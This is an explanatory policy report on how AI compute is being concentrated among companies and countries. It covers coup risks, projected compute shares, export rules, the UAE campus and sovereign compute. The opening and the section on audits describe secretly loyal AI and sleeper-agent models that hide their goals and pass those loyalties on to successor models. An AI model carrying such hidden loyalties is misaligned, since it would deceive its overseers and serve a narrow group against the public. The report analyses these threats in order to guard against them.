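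AI could also be secretly loyal. A chief executive might replace human researchers with obedient AI systems and order those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Those models would then pass the loyalty on to their successors, which an army might buy years later without knowing whom they served. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, although Forethought considered AI deception as of early 2025 basic and easy to discover. Compute matters somewhat more here because the plotter needs control over training, and an auditor with much weaker AI may not find the hidden loyalty.

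The third danger, that a few people will have exclusive access to the most powerful AI, depends most directly on compute. As training becomes more expensive, fewer companies can afford it. A company that gets ahead can buy more chips to stay ahead, and its executives can direct more of those chips to their own projects. Sharing the model would not fully solve this, because a group with most of the chips for running it could still run far more copies and let each copy work on a problem for longer.

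A coup might not require control of a whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought notes that some needed only a few battalions because other forces did not intervene. Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else might take over part of an automated army and disable the rest.

A company with no access to the army could try to build its own. In another Forethought scenario, the government moves to break up an AI company that has become a monopoly, and the chief executive orders the company's robot factories to make thousands of tiny armed drones. This route needs the most compute, as well as factories, materials and electricity. It also seems the easiest for outsiders to notice in time, whereas hidden loyalties may leave nothing to notice, which is partly why Forethought worries about them.

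### How a lead could grow

Compute can help a developer get more compute. The developer uses its chips to run experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that do research. This research produces better training methods, the developer earns more money from the resulting models, and it spends that money on more chips.

Every developer benefits from this loop, so it does not automatically favour the leader, but it could if AI suddenly made research much faster. If AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast, and a competitor gets the same speed-up three months later, the leader will by then have made progress that would previously have taken thirty months. Forethought adds that a leader with a large enough head start could lobby for restrictions on competitors or even sabotage them.

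Whether such a lead would last depends partly on how much AI research can achieve without more chips. If each advance needs a lot more computing capacity, chip production limits the pace of progress, and competitors with enough chips have time to catch up. How governments and markets divide the supply then matters a great deal. But if better algorithms are enough, one company could pull far ahead within months using its existing data centres, and a more even distribution of chips might come too late to help.

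In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other in AI development. She still thought the leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI research began to speed itself up.

### Could two companies use most of the world's compute?

Epoch AI has worked through what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing faster than everyone else. Suppose they use 20% of the world's AI compute between them and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, so after t years it is

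share = 0.20 × (4/3)ᵗ

It doubles when (4/3)ᵗ = 2, which takes ln 2 / ln (4/3), or about 2.4 years. It passes 80% shortly before the end of the fifth year. The same assumptions also imply how much of each year's new capacity the two companies would have to take, if nobody retires old chips:

| Year | Share of all AI compute at year's end | Share of capacity added that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
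| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

The growth rates are realistic for a short period. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and the world total tripled in 2025. Anthropic was probably growing faster than OpenAI, and its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But Epoch AI calls the projection naive and says there is too little evidence to treat these rates as stable trends.

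The trend would probably break before year five. In the last column of the table, everyone other than OpenAI and Anthropic, including Google, Meta and every Chinese company, would have to share 5% of the new capacity, and several of them have plenty of money and strong reasons to outbid those two.

The two companies would also run out of other people's compute to absorb. They could then keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry did the same, and Epoch AI calculates that this would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of world output, so Epoch AI thinks it could grow that fast only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

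Modestly slower growth would greatly reduce the two companies' projected share of compute. OpenAI's internal forecast implies that its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year through 2027, instead of threefold. With the same improvement in chip efficiency as before, its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year. If both companies grew at that rate, they would have 32% of the world's compute after five years, so the calculation is weak evidence that they will end up with nearly all of it.

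### Concentrated power without a coup

Hadshar, who also worked on the coup study, thinks a few people could end up making all the important decisions even without a coup. Democratic governments have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people work and pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes instead, politicians would have more reason to please the companies. Countries that depend on oil revenue often have a similar problem, known as the resource curse. People could still vote, but elections every few years might be too infrequent to have much influence over a rapidly changing economy.

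A company or country might also outgrow everyone else. Today no company earns as much as 1% of world output. If one reached 1% and then doubled its income every year while the rest of the world stood still, it would pass half of world output in about seven years and 99% in about thirteen. It would have to keep competitors from copying its technology for a very long time, which makes this one of the less likely routes. Hadshar herself calls these economic routes quite speculative.

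She also expects people to rely more and more on AI for advice, including advice about the companies that make it. In her fictional scenario, the president wants to stop a merger that would give one company control of 60% of the compute behind American AI. A council that the company helps to run uses the company's own AI for its economic models. The models predict disaster if the merger fails, and the president quietly gives up.

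Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, reserve the term for cases where a small group severely disempowers most people in a way they can't meaningfully contest or reverse. A rich company with a large market share falls far short of this definition. They treat unequal access to hardware as a separate route to it from unequal access to models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that anyone predicting permanent disempowerment has to explain why courts, elections and other means of correction would fail. Hadshar offers several possible explanations, but nobody has much evidence yet about how well AI can persuade or mislead a whole society.

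The argument about market power does not depend on superhuman AI. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and West, 2023), written for the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, describes how a shortage of chips gives power to those who have them. A new AI company usually has to get computing capacity from a large cloud company, often as credits or as part of another deal, and then finds it hard to leave. The cloud company can charge high prices and favour its own products. Vipra and West think the competition to stay dominant also leads companies to release products before they are ready. They also think so many businesses now depend on the same few suppliers that one failure can affect them all.

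OpenAI is an example of an AI company that came to depend on a cloud company for compute. It began as a non-profit, but it needed so much compute that it set up a for-profit business, and Microsoft later invested $10 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew large despite depending on cloud companies, but they had to find very rich partners, which most new companies can't do.

More recent work raises similar concerns. One of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that established companies could squeeze new AI developers through exclusive supply deals and by bundling products. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, finds that concentration increases from AI models back towards the hardware. It also draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued that market power gives a company the means and the motive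 to gain political power, which it can then use to protect its market. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled 88% of business use of language models through direct software connections, so a fault at one of them could disrupt many companies at once.

These harms are better documented than the risk of a coup, but much less extreme. Some abuses of power also don't require many chips. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems that help governments behave in authoritarian ways and found that such systems appear under every type of government and are not necessarily advanced. Spreading out the most powerful data centres would do little to stop a police force from misusing an ordinary database.

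### Spreading compute out has costs too

If several developers are closely matched, each has a reason to hurry and spend less time on safety. A developer with no rivals could stop and test a model it was worried about. Hadshar accepts that concentration could reduce the risk of AI escaping human control for this reason, but she adds that the struggle to become the one developer without rivals might first make the race worse.

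Competition can also improve safety. Companies examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and may win customers by offering a safer product. Which effect is stronger is unclear and probably depends on regulation. If a government makes every developer run the same tests, no developer can gain an advantage by skipping them.

Misuse is a harder problem for those who want to spread power widely. A system that can design weapons is dangerous both when one person controls it and when anyone can download it. Forethought proposes sharing dangerous abilities with several trusted parties, but not with everybody. For example, several government bodies could oversee military research, and the people who protect important computer systems could get new hacking tools before anyone else. Forethought would make AI help with strategy and planning much more widely available,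 because a monopoly on it would be dangerous and public access would probably do little harm.

This is a sensible compromise, but it covers access to models rather than ownership of chips. A hundred organisations could have access to the same model in one company's data centre, and that company could cut them all off.

Another objection is that ownership figures exaggerate the owners' power. The hyperscalers rent out many of their chips, as xAI does with Colossus 1, and a cloud company that wanted all its chips for a secret project would have to break contracts with customers, who would notice immediately.

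Renting compute divides power between the owner and the user. But the owner can still refuse to renew the contract, and the division protects the public only while the two sides want different things.

### One project or several

A government could end the race between its own companies by merging them. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the leading American developers would combine under the government, because a startup could not defend itself against all-out foreign espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) stressed the need to move quickly because of China's investments, but also called for safeguards like those on nuclear weapons so that no one person could use the technology unchecked. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*,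 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2026 that it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most things people can), though he did not think this very likely on the current path.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) goes through the arguments in detail. A merged project would have no Western competitors to race against, could spend more on security, and could combine everyone's chips. At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. At its recent growth rate, OpenAI would reach that total by itself in around eleven months, and the merged project would get this benefit only once.

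A larger lead over China might, in theory, make the United States safer by giving it time to slow down when AI became dangerous. But China could respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the American models, or blockading Taiwan. It might also be politically difficult to pause a project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China. Forethought concludes that the effect on the race between the two countries could go either way.

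The effect on power is clearer. When there are several developers, rival experts can expose wrongdoing, and each company has to sell good products to stay in business. If there were only one project, the government and the army would buy all their most advanced AI from it. It might be the only organisation capable of checking its models for hidden loyalties, and the AI it used to check them might have the same loyalties. The project would also work closely with the president, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

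Forethought tentatively thinks a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It describes this judgement as very uncertain. The judgement depends heavily on its researchers' estimate that the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is under 10%, which is lower than many people in the field believe. Someone who thought such a catastrophe much more likely than a coup could accept most of the analysis and still prefer a single project, provided that project really would slow down.

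There are options between a single project and several separate ones. A central project could train and test the basic models, then let many companies adapt them and sell access. Or companies could stay separate but need approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. To limit how far ahead anyone could get, Forethought also suggests making the leader sell its competitors a model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as well as chips. Forethought thinks the choice between one project and several matters less than whether either is done well or badly.

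Several countries could also run a joint AGI project. One note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) tentatively judges such a project feasible and desirable. The project could follow the model of Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites, which would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that if AI began improving itself quickly enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone having planned it. The members would have to agree on voting rules beforehand, while they still had some bargaining power.

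### Sharing control and checking for hidden loyalties

Forethought mainly recommends making it impossible for one person to use the most powerful AI alone. It says developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup, and several people should have to approve access to any version without these restrictions. Armies should buy AI from more than one independent developer, and nobody should command enough automated weapons to take over a country.

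Outside auditors looking for secret loyalties would need to examine the model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code behind it. Developers could also compute a digital fingerprint of a model as soon as training ends and store copies in several places. If anyone later altered the model, the fingerprint would no longer match.

Developers would also report who is using compute, how much and for what. Large research projects would need approval from more people, because Forethought thinks they are more likely to produce loyalties that nobody else can detect. An unexplained training run on 50,000 chips should stand out in these records, but a small one might not, and people can change an existing model for very little money, as with Llama 2. Compute records therefore have to be combined with audits of the models.

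A powerful leader could abolish many of these safeguards. Forethought admits this but thinks they would still help, because some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Hadshar also points out that stronger government oversight makes a coup by a company harder but may make one by government officials easier. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models, which Stead and Hobbs call a warning shot, has made that concern less abstract.

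### Public compute

Public compute means data centres that a government pays for and opens to researchers, small companies or the public. It would let people outside the largest companies study powerful models and build their own. For similar reasons, Hadshar suggests putting more data centres in democracies outside the United States.

Public spending on compute has been small by the industry's standards. When Vipra and West wrote in 2023, Britain planned to spend £100 million on compute, while Amazon had announced $35 billion for data centres in Virginia alone. They doubted that public money would change the market by itself. The original plan for the American National AI Research Resource, which was meant to give academics more compute, would have amounted to one or a few contracts with large cloud companies, giving those companies another customer.

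In 2024, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposed that the American government build its own AI industry, from chips to applications. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) found the proposal full of hyperbole and complained that policy reports about AI often rely on information six months out of date.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that, if the two companies fail, the government turn their research into something like the national laboratories and run their computing like a public water or electricity supply, with local or regional owners. Local or regional ownership would spread out control of compute, but nationalization would put two of the leading developers under the same government, which is close to the single project that worries Forethought. R Street Institute's *The United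 States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both government control and ownership, and notes that people have called for central control in every major technological revolution.

Other proposals would give the public a share of the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has suggested a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, that would give a public fund voting rights and board seats, according to Daily Maverick's *The surprising new socialist inclinations of Big Tech* (2026). Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, prefers small stakes without votes. Kalash worries about a government being a company's owner, customer and regulator at once, and wants strong barriers between the fund and the regulators. Stakes without votes would give the public some of the profits but leave the same people in charge of the chips. Voting shares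 would change who is in charge, but whether that made a seizure of power less likely would depend on who controlled the fund.

### Competition law

Competition authorities can block a merger between two AI developers, or stop a cloud company from buying one. They could also require cloud companies to offer chips to outside developers on the same terms as to their in-house developers. Vipra and West suggest learning from earlier rules like this for other essential infrastructure. Forethought favours keeping the stages of the AI business in separate companies, so that no firm both owns the chips and trains the models.

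These measures work against strong economic forces. Large developers can spread the cost of training over more customers, which makes it hard for small ones to compete. But this doesn't necessarily lead to a monopoly. Forethought points out that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can enter the market, split the revenue and still cover its costs.

A bigger problem is that compute could concentrate faster than courts can act. The American government's case against Google over internet search took almost four years to reach its first major ruling. In Epoch AI's projection, two companies' share of the world's compute grows from 20% to 63% in the same amount of time. Even if their share actually grows much more slowly, authorities would do better to block deals than to break companies up afterwards.

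Competition law can also hinder safety, since it may stop rival developers from agreeing to slow down. And because it applies to companies, it would not prevent Congress from merging them into a national project.

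## The case for keeping AI compute in the United States or under American operators

The Biden and Trump administrations both tried to keep most advanced AI compute under American control to stop hostile governments from using it, protect American models from theft and stay ahead of China. A government can do this by keeping the chips inside the United States, or by encouraging American companies to build and run data centres in friendly countries, using those countries' energy and money. Supporters of building at home mostly want to prevent theft and keep control of advanced AI, while supporters of building abroad worry more that other countries will otherwise buy from China.

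### Building at home

If a dangerous model is running in the United States, officials can get a court order to shut it down without another government's help, and the company can challenge that order in court. Congress can require inspections or reports on large training runs, and inspectors can drive to the site. At an American company's data centre abroad, the local police work for the host government, so US officials may need that government's help to enforce an order.

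A model's weights, the parameters that training produces, are also easier to guard in the United States. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. No foreign security service has legal power over a data center in the United States or the people who work there. Location helps much less against hackers, who can attack a server in Texas as easily as one in Abu Dhabi.

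Training models in the United States but running them abroad would not fully protect their weights, because any data centre that runs a model needs a copy of them. A developer could keep its best model in the United States and run only older ones elsewhere, but its foreign customers would then have to use a weaker model or connect to American servers.

Building at home also lets one government plan land, power stations and transmission lines together, though the United States has struggled to do so. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, and a new AI campus can wait years for electricity. That number overstates the shortage because grid queues include power stations as well as electricity users, and developers abandon many of the projects.

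People who fear a seizure of power object more fundamentally that building more AI compute in the United States would put still more of it within one government's reach. The country already has about 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022. Courts protect against a seizure of power only while officials obey them. American-run sites abroad spread power out a little, since a host government could refuse to cooperate with an American president who was breaking the law. But the same companies would run sites at home and abroad, and Washington could still pressure them.

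### How a compute lead could buy time

A country with a large lead in AI compute can take safety precautions and still stay ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. The safety bills he examined would make large developers publish safety policies, test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results. He estimated that this would add about 1% to the cost of a training run, and that later requirements, such as outside audits and location checks on chips, might add another 1%. An American developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as large.

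A simple formula turns such ratios into time, given that the compute in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. If one country has L times as much compute as another, then

lead in years = ln L / ln 5

A tenfold advantage is worth about 17 months, which is within Alexander's range. Going from 10 to 9.8 costs less than five days. A real pause would cost much more:

| American compute relative to China's | Lead | Ratio left after a six-month American pause |
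|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 17 months | 4.5 |
| 7 times | 15 months | 3.1 |
| 2 times | 5 months | 0.9 |

The middle row is close to Epoch AI's newest estimate of where the chips are. The last column assumes that American training runs stop growing for six months while Chinese ones keep growing fivefold a year. This is somewhat pessimistic, because American companies could keep installing chips during the pause and use them afterwards. The whole conversion is rough, since it also assumes that the leading developer in each country gets the same share of the national total.

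Alexander cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and about 10 times as much with it. If Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China, he writes, the advantage would shrink to about twofold. On these assumptions, the United States could easily keep its lead under ordinary safety rules and could probably keep it through a six-month pause, but not if it had already sold China enough chips to bring the ratio down to two.

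The United States has since loosened its chip export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, used to refuse licences to sell certain advanced chips to China by default. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it decides case by case.

The bigger difficulty is that the American lead over China is spread across competing companies. As Cotra noted, the three leading American developers have stayed within a few months of each other. If one of them stopped for six months, its American competitors would overtake it long before China did. The United States could give up some of its lead for safety only if the government made all American developers slow down together, or if they agreed to do so themselves, which competition law may forbid. Theft of model weights could also quickly eliminate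 a lead in models, however many chips the United States had.

A large lead might also make China try harder, as Forethought warned in discussing a merged American project. Alexander considers whether a growing American lead could move chip independence from roughly fifth to first among China's priorities. He replies that anyone who wants to keep the lead small to avoid scaring China can't also oppose safety rules on the grounds that they would shrink it. That is a fair point against some of his opponents, but it does not answer someone who wants both a small lead and strict safety rules.

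His description of Chinese strategy is a better reason to doubt that China will panic soon. He thinks China accepts being a year or two behind on models and hopes to win by using AI more widely in factories, robots and drones. But he bases this mostly on personal conversations, and the strategy could change if Chinese leaders came to believe a year's lead would be decisive.

### Building in partner countries

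The United Arab Emirates has land, money and a government that can build power stations quickly. State-backed companies there plan generation, transmission and much of the demand together. The National reports that one $6.1 billion project will combine 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries to supply one gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and that a new gas-fired plant will supply another gigawatt specifically for data centres.

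The main project is the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. At full load it would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of the UAE's electricity consumption in 2025. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 920,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt of capacity. At that ratio, the campus would hold 4.6 million, more than two and a half times as many as OpenAI had in total at the time.

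Whether such a campus adds to the compute under American operators depends on what is in short supply. If power is short, building abroad makes use of chips that would otherwise sit in warehouses. If chips are short, sending them to Abu Dhabi leaves fewer for American data centres. Epoch AI judged memory to be perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025, while The National wrote in October 2026 that electricity was increasingly the bottleneck. The Gulf sites probably add some compute and also take some chips that American data centres would have used.

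Partner countries also bring money and political commitments. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. "We are not hedging," the UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). A country that fills its data centres with American chips will probably keep relying on American companies for software, repairs and replacements, which would give Washington influence for years.

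Supporters add that if the United States refuses to sell, China will. This argument looks weaker than it sounds for now, because Chinese developers are short of chips and Huawei would have trouble also supplying several gigawatts abroad. Buyers would also take a legal risk, since BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The argument will become stronger if Chinese production catches up with Chinese demand.

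A stronger argument for building abroad is that limits on building at home don't reduce demand for compute. Developers have a reason to go elsewhere if grid queues or local opposition delay an American site, or if Congress passes strict safety rules that cover only data centres in the United States. Safety rules are therefore harder to escape if they apply to American operators wherever they build.

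However, moving chips to a partner country may give another small group a lot of power. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the company leading the UAE campus. The concern about rulers who no longer need their people's cooperation applies to that arrangement too.

### From country limits to export packages

The Biden administration tried to combine the two policies while keeping most of the compute in the United States. It issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), the rule exempted 18 allies, including Britain, France and Japan, and capped chip exports to about 120 other countries. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea remained barred from receiving the chips. The rule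 also placed export controls on the weights of advanced models.

Data-centre operators could get approval in advance if they met security conditions and stayed within limits on where they put their chips. An American operator with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside the 18 allies. To put a one-gigawatt cluster in the UAE by this route, a company would have needed about 14 gigawatts of similar capacity worldwide, while OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

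Chip designers and many of the affected countries objected to the limits on AI chip exports. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and AMD argued the limits could push countries towards Chinese technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they might not be able to rely on the United States for AI.

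The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. They promised a replacement and said they would "maintain global AI dominance", which is a different goal from buying time for safety work.

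The two governments announced the UAE campus during President Trump's visit to the Gulf that same week. Its first phase, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, brings together G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The first chips for the UAE campus had arrived by May 2026, and on 10 July BIS announced it was easing export controls for the UAE. The first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026, but The National could not establish in October how far the work had progressed, and everything beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned.

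Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed in July 2025, set up the American AI Exports Program to create a standard offer for other countries. Groups of companies apply to sell a "full-stack" package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, which American diplomats then promote abroad. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), an American company must lead each group, and the program excludes Chinese companies and technology. A package automatically meets the test for American hardware if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from US manufacturing. That may be hard while TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan.

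The department received 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026) and chose 33 groups on 16 November 2026. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "super intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chosen groups get faster export licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal without offering the full package.

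The AI Exports Program may not change much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use it for economic statecraft rather than to approve deals companies would pursue anyway. Selected packages don't necessarily include data centres abroad. Salesforce's package, for example, mostly offers AI agents and data tools that run on its existing cloud.

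Pax Silica, a US-led declaration, covers the supply chain behind data centres. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) lists 14 signatories as of April 2026, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, India, Qatar and the UAE. Taiwan had not signed, but it endorsed the declaration in a joint statement with the United States on 27 January. Signing does not protect supplies from war. Qatar makes about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, and had to halt production during the Iran war.

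The long-promised replacement for the diffusion rule arrived on 19 November 2026. Most of it concerns Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, but it also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted from these five countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA.

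In late 2026, American policy relies on licences for particular countries and customers, and sets no fixed share of compute that must stay in the United States. In the five countries on the new list, it gives American operators an advantage over local ones. The policy may not be stable, because the government seems divided. WilmerHale notes that BIS described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and reads this as a sign that departments disagreed over whether to issue it.

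### What a host government can do

A host government can cut off a data centre within a day by ordering the electricity company or network operator to disconnect it. Backup generators work only until their fuel runs out, and they can't restore a network connection.

If the host seized the site, it would get the chips as well. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE alone should hold the equivalent of more than 180,000 H100s. That is about 240 times as much compute as Chinese companies may rent from a data centre before its suppliers need an American licence. The operator could delete the model weights remotely if it had enough warning, and if any copies were encrypted, it could keep the keys in the United States. Nvidia could withhold software updates and spare parts, but the host might still get years of use out of the chips.

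Officials could disguise an attack as an inspection by arriving with a plausible legal reason, then copying data or attaching equipment to the machines. Encryption protects a model's weights in storage, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Some AI chips can shield data while processing it and prove to a distant owner which software they are running. These protections are less reliable against experts who have plenty of time alone with the hardware.

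Contracts can reduce these risks by specifying who employs the staff, who holds the encryption keys, when outsiders may enter and which court or arbitrator will hear a dispute. They can also promise compensation if the host takes the site, but collecting it might take years, and arbitration can't undo the theft of a model.

The American government can add conditions to export licences. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre may need new permission before using its existing chips to serve restricted customers, and The National Law Review notes that exporters must warn buyers about this. The main penalty for a host or operator that breaks its promises is losing access to future chips. That is a serious threat to a country that wants to keep expanding its compute, and the UAE also has investments in the United States that American courts could reach. The threat of losing chips would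 matter much less to a government that had already decided to break with Washington.

### Damage in the Iran war

American companies' data centres abroad have already been attacked. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes. Zawya's *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, a Reuters report, describes the attack as the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data centre. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Several banks and payment companies in the Gulf had outages.

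Cloud companies prepare for accidents by dividing each region into separate zones, so that if one fails, the others can take over. But in the UAE, the strikes knocked out two of the three zones at once. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April, taking the whole region offline. In September, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

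American ownership may have made these sites more attractive targets. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there. AWS declined to comment. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE and showing a map of its supposed location. Stargate UAE is near an air base that hosts American troops. None of the confirmed damage was at Stargate UAE.

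Even so, the UAE began to rethink the campus. Reuters' sources said in September that it would probably become a network of data centres across the country, some underground, with air defences and extra power and cooling. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The National points out that every additional site needs its own grid connection and backup power, and that splitting a cluster can slow training. Epoch AI's hypothetical 23-site training run suggests the slowdown could be small with good fibre links, so protecting and powering the sites may be the larger expense.

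A data centre in Virginia is much further from Iran's drones than one in the Gulf, though saboteurs could still reach it. AWS was able to advise its Gulf customers to move to other regions because it had spare capacity there. A developer that lost a gigawatt of AI chips could restore its models from copies kept elsewhere, but would need to replace at least 900,000 H100-equivalents during a chip shortage.

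## The case for countries holding their own compute

Many governments outside the United States and China now want computing capacity that they control. They mostly worry that another government or a few foreign companies could decide which AI their banks, hospitals and armies may use. A country can host an American company's data centre, as the UAE does, and still have little say over what runs there.

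Supporters of nationally held compute argue that renting is commercially risky. When chips are scarce, a cloud company can raise its prices or serve its largest customers first, and those customers rarely include a small country's universities and startups. Renting also exposes a country to spying, because American and Chinese laws can force cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad.

A foreign supplier can also cut a country off. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) gives two examples involving satellite companies. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink in the area. In 2026, Planet Labs said it would withhold most images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request.

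Finally, a country with no compute and no models has little to offer or withhold when others negotiate rules for AI, even though the results will affect it.

### Four degrees of independence

Governments use "sovereign compute" for several quite different things:

| What the country has | What it gains | Who can still interfere |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre on home soil | Its courts and police can reach the building | The foreign operator and that operator's government |
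| A domestic operator | No foreign cloud company can lock its users out | Governments that control chip exports |
| Domestic chips | It can replace and add chips without permission | Suppliers of chipmaking machines and memory |
| Domestic models | No foreign developer can withdraw the model | Whoever supplies or operates the chips |

A country can have one of these without the ones above it. South Korea began pushing for its own language models after OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between Korea and Japan, which contradicts the Korean government's position. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and warns that companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and models, which lets the sellers decide what "sovereign" means. It compares the buyers to Middle Eastern countries whose oil British and American companies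 once controlled under long concessions.

Think tanks also use the term "sovereign AI" loosely. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends "sovereign AI" strategies to middle powers, which are countries with some international influence but far less than the United States or China. For many of them, it describes full alignment with one superpower in exchange for guaranteed access as the most coherent route. That may be sensible advice, but a country that followed it would still need the superpower's consent for that access.

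### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

International law gives governments two common grounds for claiming authority over a data centre. The territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens on its soil, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they operate. When two governments have a claim to the same site, whether either can control it depends on that government's power to enforce orders, the company's cooperation and any agreement between the two countries.

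In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), Richardson, Yi and colleagues estimated how often a data centre outside the United States is subject to a foreign government in this way. In 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether each of 193 countries had any sovereign compute projects, such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They used the answers to find news articles, government announcements and industry reports, checked everything they recorded by hand, and ran their own searches where Perplexity found nothing clear.

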